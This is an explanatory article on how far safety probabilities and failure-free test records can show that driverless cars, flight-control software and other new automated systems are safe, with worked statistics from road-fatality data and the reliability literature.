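# Can probability estimates predict the safety of new automated systems?

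## What does a safety probability say, and where does it come from?

A safety probability is the likelihood that a system will cause harm over a given amount of use. It may be expressed as deaths per mile for a car, serious accidents per year for a nuclear reactor, or failures per flight hour for an aircraft's controls. Engineers design systems to meet such numbers, and regulators use them to set limits. Companies now also quote them for driverless cars and other automated systems, often as evidence that the machine is safer than the person it replaces.

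The claim that a way of travelling causes "fewer than one death per 100 million miles" can be true or false depending on the period measured and which deaths are counted. For American roads as a whole, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, counts the deaths. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) puts January to March 2026 at 7,770 deaths over 781.1 billion vehicle miles. That is 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles, just low enough for the claim to be true. The rate for the first six months of the year was 1.02, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), which makes the claim false for that period. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 1.12 for the same six months.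 The Council, a nonprofit, counts people who die within 100 days of a crash and includes private roads such as car parks and driveways, while NHTSA counts only those who die within 30 days and excludes private roads.

The national average also combines very different risks. NHTSA's state estimates for the first quarter range from 0.38 deaths per 100 million miles in Alaska to 1.60 in Mississippi. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) reports 28 deaths per 100 million miles for motorcyclists in 2024 and 0.78 for people in passenger cars. The passenger-car figure excludes pedestrians hit by those cars.

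These numbers don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. The claim is neither true nor false until someone specifies whose deaths count, how soon after the crash they must occur, and which roads and months are included. Even then, it is a claim about the past. If a company makes the same claim about a car it is about to launch, it is making a forecast, and no count of past deaths can show in advance whether that forecast is right.

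### Risk as three questions

Risk analysts still take their basic definition from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences are if it does. Each possible course of events, or scenario, gets one line in a list, with its description $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its damage $x_i$. The risk is the whole list:

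$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}$$

Expected loss compresses the list into one number. The analyst multiplies each probability by its damage and adds up the results:

$$L = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

Suppose one machine has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that kills one person, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a thousand. Both have an expected loss of 0.01 deaths a year, but few people would call them equally risky. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick thought the popular formula "risk is probability times consequence" was misleading. They preferred "probability *and* consequence", and drew risk as a curve showing the chance of at least a given amount of damage.

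Deaths per 100 million miles is an expected loss of this kind. Someone who sees only the rate cannot tell frequent single deaths from a rare catastrophe. The rate also leaves out injuries and what a death means to the people who live through it. Paté-Cornell (2025) writes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that expected value is useful to a decision maker who cares about average losses but insufficient for one who puts more weight on the extremes.

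The spread of outcomes matters even when the possible harms are not catastrophic, because a risk estimate based on the average alone can be too high or too low. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from hiring software, where a common rule treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 0.8 of the most-selected group's. When two tools both have an expected ratio of 0.85, the more variable one can be over 60 per cent more likely to produce an unfair result. When the expected ratio is 0.75, more variability makes an unfair result less likely.

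There is still a case for a single number, because when two risk curves cross, nobody can say which risk is larger without a rule for weighing small losses against large ones. Kaplan and Garrick accept that an analyst can apply such a rule to get a single figure, but they object to how much information is lost.

Critics of an early reactor safety study raised a harder objection, that any list of scenarios is finite and may leave out ones nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category called "other" and giving it a probability too, using the fact that nothing in that category has happened yet. They also pointed out that the list for every alternative to building reactors is incomplete in the same way. Both replies seem fair, but a short period without such an event is weak evidence, so the probability of "other" is least constrained for new systems.

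### Frequency and degree of belief

The $p$ in the list can mean either a frequency, the share of trials in which something happens, or a degree of belief, a measure of how confident someone is given what they know. Kaplan and Garrick used "probability" only for degrees of belief, and thought that much of the long quarrel between the two schools came from using the same word for both meanings.

On the strictest frequency reading, a probability is the share of actual cases in which an event occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that a coin nobody ever tosses then has no probability of heads, and a coin tossed once has a probability of either 0 or 1. Like the untossed coin, a driverless car has no crash probability on the morning of its launch. Many frequentists therefore define probability as the share that *would* result if the trials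 went on forever. This gives the new car a crash rate, but nobody can observe it, and no finite number of trials logically limits what it could be. Statisticians infer the rate from the record by adding assumptions, chiefly that the system, its use and its surroundings stay the same from the record to the forecast. If they do, a long record with few accidents makes a high accident rate implausible, but otherwise the record only describes the past.

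A frequency also depends on the group of cases it is calculated from, called the reference class, and any single case belongs to many groups. The Encyclopedia gives the example of one man's chance of living to 80, which differs depending on whether he is grouped with males, non-smokers or philosophy professors. Choosing a group is fairly easy for a motorcyclist, because counts for motorcyclists exist and their risk is very different from that of other road users. For a driverless taxi, the possible groups include all human-driven cars, only new cars, taxis in the same city, and taxis running the previous version of the same software.

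If a probability is a degree of belief, a system with no history can have one before anyone switches it on. Kaplan and Garrick define a scale for these beliefs using a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower, and a person can have the same confidence about an event that will happen once or never, such as a horse race or a reactor accident. But the number describes that person's state of knowledge. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who would have said it wasn't risky to reach into his mailbox, because he didn't know there was a rattlesnake in it.

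Bayesians disagree about how far two careful assessors may differ. Kaplan and Garrick follow the physicist E. T. Jaynes in holding that people with identical information must reach identical probabilities. Orthodox Bayesians in the tradition of the statistician Bruno de Finetti require only that a person's beliefs obey the rules of probability and change in the proper way as evidence arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this permits beliefs most people would call crazy. The dispute hardly matters when there is a long and relevant record, because the evidence usually brings different starting estimates closer together. A new system has little such evidence, so the estimates may stay far apart.

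The two readings can work together. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish the question "will the next toss be heads?" from "what share of 10,000 tosses will be heads?" Suppose one coin is known to be fair and another has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. The probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both coins. Over 10,000 tosses, the fair coin will give close to 5,000 heads, while the trick coin will give all heads or none. A single "50 per cent" hides this difference, so an honest statement about the trick coin should give the possible frequencies and how likely each is thought to be. With a new vehicle design, one passenger on one trip may face the same probability either way, but a city about to admit 10,000 copies has reason to ask whether that probability is a known frequency or reflects uncertainty about the frequency. For AI systems, Wilson and colleagues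 recommend that assessors give a range where they lack knowledge, such as 25 to 50 per cent instead of 40, and state how strong the knowledge behind it is.

### Counting, modelling and asking

Safety numbers come from counting past failures, from calculating with a model of accidents, and from the judgement of experts.

NHTSA counts deaths and divides them by miles driven. This still involves some modelling, because the agency projects the 2026 figures by regression from early reports and monthly state counts. It will revise them as the full records come in.

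Analysts use a model when an accident is too rare to count. Paté-Cornell describes an analysis of the space shuttle's heat shield, which consisted of about 25,000 tiles glued to the orbiter's skin. She and a colleague mapped how much debris hit each zone of the surface, how hot it got, how easily the loss of one tile would lead to the loss of its neighbours, and how vulnerable the equipment underneath was. They treated an accident as a chain of events, whose probability is the probability of the first event times the probability of each later event *given* the ones before it. Adding these probabilities over the whole surface, they estimated that the tiles contributed about 1 in 1,000 per mission to the chance of losing the shuttle, roughly a tenth of the total. Fault trees, a tool for reactors and aircraft, organise the same kind of multiplication.

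Analysts rely on expert judgement when they have neither counts nor physics to work from. In Paté-Cornell's study of anaesthesia, hospital statistics gave the overall risk of death or brain damage, on the order of 1 in 10,000 operations. They did not show how an accident unfolds, such as how long a practitioner takes to notice a disconnected oxygen tube and reconnect it, so the analysts asked anaesthetists, surgeons and nurses. They put the answers into their model and estimated that one day of simulator training a year for experienced practitioners would cut the risk by 16 per cent, provided the training restores what people have forgotten. Paté-Cornell warns that experts can be biased and that some are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge.

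In practice, estimates mix these sources. Paté-Cornell's list includes two more, tests and "surrogate" data from similar equipment elsewhere, but both are counts made on something other than the system in service. Their value depends on how closely the equipment tested or observed resembles that system, which an expert has to judge.

### Rates, bounds and updated beliefs

Exposure is the amount of use over which harm could have occurred. Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre, says in its glossary of reliability statistics that the unit must be stated explicitly, because a reactor-year in operation differs from a calendar year on site. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. If the rate is constant, each mile a vehicle drives carries the same risk, so doubling the miles doubles the expected failures. Hardware engineers picture a product's failure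 rate over its life as a bathtub-shaped curve, which is high at first while defects come out, flat in the middle, and rises again with wear. Fries notes in *Hardware Data Analysis* that the usual calculations and the handbooks of published failure rates assume the constant rate of the flat part.

A confidence bound is a limit on the failure rate, computed by a method that is right in a stated share of repeated cases. Alaska's rate of 0.38 is based on five deaths. If that count is exact and the deaths were independent, the standard 95 per cent upper bound is about 10.5 deaths, or a rate of about 0.8. Idaho National Laboratory explains that, across many data sets, 95 per cent of such bounds will be correct, but any particular bound either is or is not correct. The percentage therefore describes the method, and does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that Alaska's true rate is below 0.8.

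To say how probable it is that the rate lies below some value, an analyst needs a prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the new evidence. Bayes' theorem turns the prior into a posterior, the probabilities afterwards:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here $H$ is a hypothesis about the rate and $E$ the evidence. Kaplan and Garrick apply this to turbine shutdowns at a power plant, with general engineering knowledge and the experience of "similar" plants in the prior, and the plant's own history as the evidence. In an invented example, a plant of this type averages either one or four shutdowns a year, and this one has three in its first year. An analyst who began at even odds should now give the higher rate a probability of about 76 per cent. With the same evidence, an analyst who began by giving the higher rate only 10 per cent should now give it about 26 per cent.

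### Estimating, predicting and confirming

Estimating a rate, predicting an outcome and confirming that a system is safe are separate tasks, and success at one does not imply success at the others.

American roads had 36,355 deaths in 2019, a rate of 1.11 per 100 million miles driven. Chance variation in a count that large is only about half a per cent, so the figure was an excellent estimate for 2019, but it was a poor prediction for 2020. The pandemic reduced driving, and TRIP reports that miles fell by 11 per cent while deaths rose by 7 per cent, which raised the rate by about a fifth, to 1.34. More data from 2019 would not have improved the prediction, because the conditions changed.

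Predictions are uncertain even when conditions don't change. A fleet with a true rate of one death per 100 million miles has about a 37 per cent chance of having no deaths in its next 100 million miles. Alaska had 14 road deaths in the first quarter of 2025 and five in the first quarter of 2026, but those counts are too little evidence to conclude that the state's roads became nearly three times safer in a year.

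Confirming a hypothesis takes more than "accepting" it in a statistical test. In Idaho National Laboratory's glossary, accepting a hypothesis means only giving it the benefit of the doubt when the evidence against it is weak. A hypothesis can be accepted this way because the test was too short to find anything. The glossary also gives an industrial example. After maintenance, engineers test a standby system and, if it fails, keep repairing it until it passes. The pass can show that the system has no hidden fault at that moment, but it provides no information about the chance of failure on a later demand.

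Confirming that a system is safe also requires a standard for what is safe enough, which a failure rate doesn't provide. Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because people accept a risk for the benefits that come with it, and only if they cannot get the same benefits more safely. A rate of 0.9 might be acceptable for a new car, but not if a cheap repair would halve it.

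All of this is hardest for a novel system, one whose design, use or surroundings differ from past cases in ways that may affect its failures. Driving software that has been used only on dry streets may be novel in snow, even if its code is unchanged. Novelty can also be partial. Paté-Cornell recalls that the designers of the first nuclear power plants had no operating record from such plants, so they took their best data from the reactors in US Navy submarines. That was sensible, but it relied on a judgement that the two kinds of reactor would fail in similar ways. New evidence can undermine such a judgement, and Paté-Cornell notes that it sometimes increases uncertainty by revealing a scenario nobody had imagined.

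## How much failure-free use would show that a system is safe?

The most direct way to find out whether a system is safe is to use it and see whether it fails. A record without failures limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be, and the limit falls as the record grows. The length of record needed depends on the target failure rate. Engineers have completed enough failure-free tests to meet the target for a nuclear reactor's shutdown software. A test fleet of 100 driverless cars would need more than a decade to show that the cars cause few enough deaths, and nobody could test an airliner's flight-control software for long enough before it went into service.

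### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car has the same small chance $F$ of a fatal failure on every mile, and what happens on one mile has no effect on the next. Real cars don't meet these conditions. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warned that every software update may invalidate earlier experience. Strigini (2025), a reliability researcher in the same discussion, agreed that such assumptions are normally wrong but thought calculating with them was still useful, because it shows whether a claim would hold even in the best possible conditions.

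The car's reliability, $R = 1 - F$, is its chance of getting through one mile without a failure, so its chance of getting through $n$ miles is $R^n$. If the true failure rate is $F$ or higher, a clean record of $n$ miles has a probability of at most $R^n$. Once $n$ is large enough to bring $R^n$ down to 0.05, a car that bad would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of producing such a record, and an assessor who sees one can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below $F$. For any confidence level $C$, the relation is

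$$C = 1 - R^n \quad\text{and therefore}\quad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

When $F$ is small, $\ln(R)$ is almost exactly $-F$. Since $\ln(0.05)$ is about $-3$, the formula has a convenient shortcut at 95 per cent confidence:

$$n \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

A car would have to drive about three million miles without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails less than once per million miles. For 99 per cent confidence, it would have to drive about 4.6 million miles without a failure.

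The same arithmetic applies to systems that act only on demand. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calculates that 99 per cent confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 demands takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and that 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Tests of this size are feasible. The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, partly because a simpler hard-wired system backed it up. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, report that statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the software met this requirement. They also think the assumptions were reasonable in this case, since a year may pass between demands.

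The test is hard to pass, even for a safe car. A car whose failure rate exactly equals the target has only a 5 per cent chance of completing $3/F$ miles without a failure. A car twice as safe as the target has a 22 per cent chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74 per cent chance. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that the car misses the target, although it ends the test. An assessor who decides beforehand to allow one failure needs a longer test, of about $4.7/F$ miles.

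How much a failure should count against a system also depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) compares conservative assessors of a car's image-classification software. If the software makes no mistakes, they all reach 95 per cent confidence after the same number of classifications. After one mistake, they need different amounts of further evidence, and one loses all confidence and can never regain it, however long the software then runs without error.

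### Miles for a driverless car

The best-known application of the bound is Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They took as their benchmark the 32,719 people who died on American roads in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The shortcut gives

$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

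A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and it would have to do so without anyone dying.

Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. The absence of deaths was almost no evidence about fatal risk, because over that distance the bound only rules out death rates above about 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

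The required distance grows as human driving gets safer, which is why Kalra and Paddock call human performance a moving target. In 1994 the American fatality rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles, and a driverless car would have needed only about 173 million miles without a fatality to show that it was no worse than human drivers. The rate for 2025 was 1.10, according to TRIP, which is close to Kalra and Paddock's benchmark. At the rate of 1.02 that NHTSA estimates for the first half of 2026, the car would need about 294 million miles.

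A clean record only puts a ceiling on the rate. Estimating the rate itself takes failures, because the estimate comes from counting them. If a fleet has $x$ deaths, the 95 per cent margin of error is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ of the estimate. For a margin of 20 per cent, the fleet needs

$$x = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 96 \text{ deaths}$$

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

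Showing that a car is *better* than human drivers is harder still if the improvement is small. Suppose its true death rate is 20 per cent below the human one. After 5 billion miles there would be only an even chance that the difference was statistically significant, and raising that chance to 80 per cent would take 11 billion miles. For a 5 per cent improvement, the same 80 per cent chance would take 215 billion miles, which the 100 cars would need nearly 10,000 years to drive. The distances are much shorter for injuries and crashes, because these are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

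| Miles needed, at 95% confidence, to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| a rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A company can learn a good deal about crashes from a test fleet. To estimate deaths from that data, it has to assume that the same proportion of crashes is fatal with software driving as with people driving, and there is no obvious reason why that should be true. The figures for human drivers are also uncertain because many crashes and injuries go unreported, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

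A similar calculation appears in ISO 21448, an international standard for car safety. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) work through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking. The system fails if it brakes for no reason, which can cause a rear-end collision, and it should do this no more often than human drivers cause such collisions. They report that for more highly automated cars, the same method requires test distances that nobody could feasibly drive. They reviewed ways of reducing the distance and found that all had substantial gaps and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

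### Hours for flight-control software

Two papers had made the same argument about aerospace software in 1993, more than twenty years before the RAND study. Ladkin (2025), who started the mailing-list discussion, was disappointed that the study cites neither. One of them is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993).

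Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli accept that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. But a faulty program fails only on certain inputs, and those inputs arrive unpredictably from the outside world, so the failures are random in time even though the fault has been there from the start.

They consider a system that must have a failure probability of no more than $10^{-9}$, one in a billion, over a 10-hour mission. With a constant failure rate, its mean time to failure is

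$$\mu = \frac{10}{-\ln(1-10^{-9})} \approx 10^{10} \text{ hours}$$

If engineers run $n$ copies of a system, replace any that fail, and stop after $r$ failures, the test lasts $\mu r/n$ hours on average, where $\mu$ is the mean time to failure. If $\mu$ is $10^{10}$ hours, waiting for one failure takes an average of 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli say that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies at once.

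Even 114 years of testing would not be enough to judge the system reliably. The first failure could come early or late by luck, so a test that ends with it has a large chance of passing a bad system or rejecting a good one. Suppose engineers want to distinguish a system that meets the requirement from one ten times worse, with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting the good one and a 1 per cent chance of wrongly accepting the bad one. They would have to wait for three failures, which would take an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies running.

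Civil aviation commonly requires that a system have fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), the other paper Ladkin had in mind, shows why this requirement isn't absurd. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets it has about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

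Running the test faster than real time helps only in special cases. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the test for $10^{-9}$ would take 1.32 years. A flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at the same speed would save no time. Computers are now much faster and cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their paper after twenty years, accept that engineers can simulate far more operation than before. But they point out that the doubt is then about the simulation, and about whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

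### Why fixing bugs does not shorten the test

Developers usually run a program until it fails, find and repair the fault, and run it again. The times between failures usually get longer, and a reliability growth model extends that trend to estimate how reliable the latest version is. If the trend were dependable, engineers could perhaps claim a very low failure rate without running the program long enough to observe it.

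Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier NASA experiment. One program, A1, failed on about 98 per cent of inputs at the first stage and about 0.08 per cent by the sixth. They fitted a line to the logarithm of these rates, and on that line each repair cuts the failure rate to about a quarter of what it was. At ten inputs a second, a target failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a 10-hour mission allows a failure probability of $2.78 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. According to the fitted line, the program reaches that level after developers remove 23 bugs.

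But the engineers have to find the 23rd bug before they can remove it. By then the program fails on about one input in $10^{14}$, so at a tenth of a second per input, finding the bug would take about 340,000 years on average. For the other five programs in the experiment, the expected wait for the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Using the model shortens testing very little, because the last bug that matters causes failures almost as rare as those the engineers want to rule out. These estimates also assume that a line fitted to six points still holds at failure rates more than a hundred billion times lower.

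Real debugging follows the same pattern at ordinary levels of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures of a military-style command and control system under test. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures it was 70 times as long, so each further gain in reliability required more testing than the last. This happens because faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Testing tends to reveal the frequent ones early, which leaves many rare ones that are hard to find and whose removal improves reliability only slightly. In data on large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each have caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

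A repair can also introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it could be than the old one. Growth models mostly assume that repairs are perfect, or average out the bad ones. Littlewood regards this as the most serious objection to using these models for safety-critical software, more serious even than the long testing times. The cautious alternative is to treat the program as new after its latest repair, and to apply the zero-failure bound to only the failure-free use since then.

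### What a Bayesian can conclude from a clean record

The calculations so far put limits on a failure rate that nobody can observe. A regulator or passenger may simply want to know how likely the system is to work without failure during its next period of use. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian method because it answers that question directly, although it needs a prior.

Let the unknown failure rate be $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of $t_0$ hours without a failure is then $e^{-\lambda t_0}$. For an observer who has no idea what the rate is, Littlewood and Strigini give every value of $\lambda$ the same prior weight. Bayes' theorem turns this into the posterior

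$$p(\lambda \mid t_0 \text{ clean hours}) = t_0\, e^{-\lambda t_0}$$

If the rate is $\lambda$, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Averaging this over all the rates, weighted by the posterior, gives

$$P(\text{survive a further } t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0\, e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, the result is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It has a 1 in 11 chance of lasting another 10,000 hours, and about a one in a million chance of lasting another billion. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years.

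About 95 per cent of the posterior probability is on failure rates below $3/t_0$, which matches the earlier bound from the shortcut. The required tests are therefore long under either school of statistics.

This prior can be challenged, though. Giving equal weight to every failure *rate* gives unequal weight to different *mean times to failure*, and it is unclear why ignorance should mean equal weight for rates rather than for mean times. Another common prior, with weight proportional to $1/\lambda$, doesn't work when there have been no failures, because the posterior probabilities then don't add up to one. Littlewood and Strigini concede that their own version is rather unrealistic. An aircraft's assessors know something about how it was designed, and may reasonably start more optimistic.

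They therefore asked how optimistic an observer would have to be before the test to conclude afterwards that the system met its requirement. In their example, the requirement is a median time to failure of a million hours, and the system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure. In one case where the observer is just optimistic enough, they give the system a 46 per cent chance of surviving a million hours before the test begins. The 1,000 hours of testing raise this to 50 per cent, the minimum required.

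A failure-free test contributes even less when the target is a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour. Suppose an assessor thinks that a flight-control system either meets that target or fails once in 100,000 hours on average, which is 10,000 times too often. The system then completes 10,000 hours without a failure. The bad version would have done so about 90 per cent of the time, so an assessor who began at even odds should now be only about 52 per cent confident in the good version. To end up 95 per cent confident, the assessor had to start at 94.5 per cent. Nearly all of that confidence comes from whatever justified the prior, such as the design methods or experience with similar systems.

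The same 10,000 hours would have been excellent evidence against the much higher rate of one failure in 1,000 hours, because only about 1 in 22,000 systems with that rate would have got through the test. A clean record is strong evidence against failure rates well above $1/t_0$, but it can't distinguish between rates well below it, which include the rates required for aircraft.

A small doubt about the prior can also dominate the result. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in 10 million flights, while the other 10 per cent have one accident in every 100 flights. Someone who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is faces a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000:

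$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-3}$$

That is 10,000 times the advertised figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the certificate is wrong. In this example, safe operation would quickly reduce that doubt, because hardly any of the bad models would complete 1,000 flights without an accident. But the people on board those flights would be exposed to the risk.

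### Large fleets and the timing of evidence

Jones (2025), a software engineering researcher, objected on the mailing list in December 2025 that the centuries in these calculations come from assuming tiny fleets. Jones accepted Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic but called their 400-year calculation "just silly" and asked why they had assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for one hour a day, 250 days a year, at 25 miles per hour, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Jones added that Tesla alone sells over a million cars a year.

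Jones has a point about the arithmetic. The target determines the number of miles, but the number of years also depends on an assumption about the fleet, and that assumption is now dated. In 2016 no known driverless fleet had as many as 100 cars, and Google's had 55. Jones's fleet would cover the 275 million miles needed for the zero-failure bound in just over five months.

In a reply the same day, Strigini said that Kalra and Paddock were asking how anyone could show that a vehicle is safe enough to allow in large numbers, not whether one already on the roads in large numbers has proved safe enough. A test fleet of 100 fits the situation before large-scale use. Strigini compared this with airliners. The statistics show that most large types have had few accidents, but when a new type comes up for certification, the authorities have to judge whether it will be like those or will be one of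 the rare types that kill many passengers before anyone corrects the design.

Both of them can be right, since a large fleet gathers the evidence quickly, but only by exposing the public to the risk being measured. If Jones's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, about 96 people would die before anyone knew the cars' death rate to within 20 per cent. Those would not be additional deaths if the cars replaced the same amount of human driving. If the cars were five times as dangerous, they would kill nearly three people a month, where human drivers would have killed one about every seven weeks. A regulator would probably notice within a few months, which is an advantage of the large fleet, but by then the additional deaths would have happened. Driverless-taxi companies such as Waymo gather their miles this way, with members of the public on board.

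Even a large fleet would not fly enough hours in its lifetime to show that a system meets the strictest aviation targets. Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly about 100 million hours over 30 years. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, as many as about 30 such fleets would fly in their lifetimes.

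Strigini also mentioned another RAND report, which recommended introducing driverless cars early, even though they are hard to prove safe, so that they would make the roads much safer sooner. Strigini thinks this raises an ethical question about transferring risk between future and current users. The number of miles needed to show safety cannot settle that question, because the passengers in the first cars and the pedestrians around them may not be the people who benefit from what is learned by exposing them to the risk.

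## Why might a good record not carry over to the next system?

The mileage calculations assume that future driving will be like the driving in the record. People who distrust a good record often doubt this because the record comes from a different system or different conditions. They tend to confuse this doubt with two others, that the record is too short and that no amount of past success makes the future certain. The three doubts need separate answers, because a record's length is independent of its relevance, and even a long, relevant record doesn't give certainty.

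### Certainty, length and relevance

The philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past. It can't be proved by logic, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature will change, or from experience, because arguing that the future will resemble the past because it always has assumes the conclusion. Philosophers call this the problem of induction. Bertrand Russell illustrated it in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) with a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck.

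Hume's argument applies to bridges as much as to AI. A bridge that has carried traffic for fifty years could collapse tomorrow without logical contradiction. The argument is therefore no reason to trust bridges and distrust driverless cars. Nor is it a reason to prefer human drivers, because we also rely on experience when we expect people to drive tomorrow much as they did yesterday.

In *The Past is no Predictor of the Future*, a talk on air traffic management, Johnson (2017) cites Hume as a reason to have no confidence in assessments of cyber risk, because "we cannot trust induction". But by that reasoning nobody could trust a forecast of metal fatigue either. A better reason to doubt a forecast of cyber attacks is that conditions change as attackers change their methods.

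More use can lengthen a record that is too short, although that may take hundreds of millions of miles, but it doesn't help if the record comes from the wrong conditions and the new use does too. Russell's chicken had a record of this kind. Every meal lengthened it, so a chicken that applied the zero-failure bound would have been most confident on the morning it was killed. Knowing why the farmer was feeding it would have told it more about its safety than another thousand meals.

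### What has to stay the same

Let $x$ stand for the circumstances of one use of a system, including its inputs, its surroundings, the person using it and anything it has stored from earlier uses. Let $f(x)$ be its chance of failing in those circumstances. If $Q(x)$ is the share of the record that took place in circumstances $x$, and $P(x)$ is the share of future use that will, then

$$\lambda_{\text{past}} = \sum_x Q(x)\,f(x) \qquad\qquad \lambda_{\text{future}} = \sum_x P(x)\,f'(x)$$

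where $f'$ describes the system as it will be by then. A failure-free record limits only $\lambda_{\text{past}}$. If $f' = f$ and $P = Q$, conditions are stable and the same limit holds for the future. A change in either could also make the system safer, but the record cannot show which way the rate has moved.

Many reliability models treat each run of a program as a trial with the same chance of success. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that software rarely meets this assumption. For example, a program that counts its runs might give a wrong answer when the counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. It would work 65,535 times in a row and then fail on the next run.

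Another of their examples is a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and it will fail the next day. From that record, the zero-failure bound gives 95 per cent confidence that the program fails less than once in about 11,700 hours. This is correct as a long-run average, because the program fails only once every four years, but it is useless as a forecast for the next day.

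The result is worse for a fleet. A thousand copies of the program would run for a total of 35 million hours without a failure, which seems to show a rate below one failure in 11.7 million hours. Then all thousand would fail on the same day. Their true average rate is more than 300 times the supposed limit. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but they all have the same fault, and the same date triggers it in all of them. Jones's fleet of 100,000 cars could mislead in a similar way, because it would accumulate miles quickly but the cars might all run the same software.

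Industry standards differ on the use of such statistics. Daniels and Tudor note that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing, while the aviation software standard DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software reliability, on the grounds that no known method is trustworthy enough. Littlewood and Strigini, who use statistical models of software failure, wrote in 1993 that test cases must be statistically representative of real use. On their approach, the leap-year program was badly tested. If the testers had drawn dates at random from the whole four-year cycle, about one run in 1,461 would have fallen on 29 February. But they would first have had to realise that the date mattered, and it is very hard to identify everything in a program's surroundings that it depends on.

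Software updates change $f$. Daniels and Tudor hold that a reliability claim covers only the version tested, on the same hardware, and that the count starts again with each new version unless someone can justify keeping the old data. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and gets new software every ten weeks. If each version starts from zero, none will have more than 20 million miles. Even with no deaths, that many miles would rule out only death rates above 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate.

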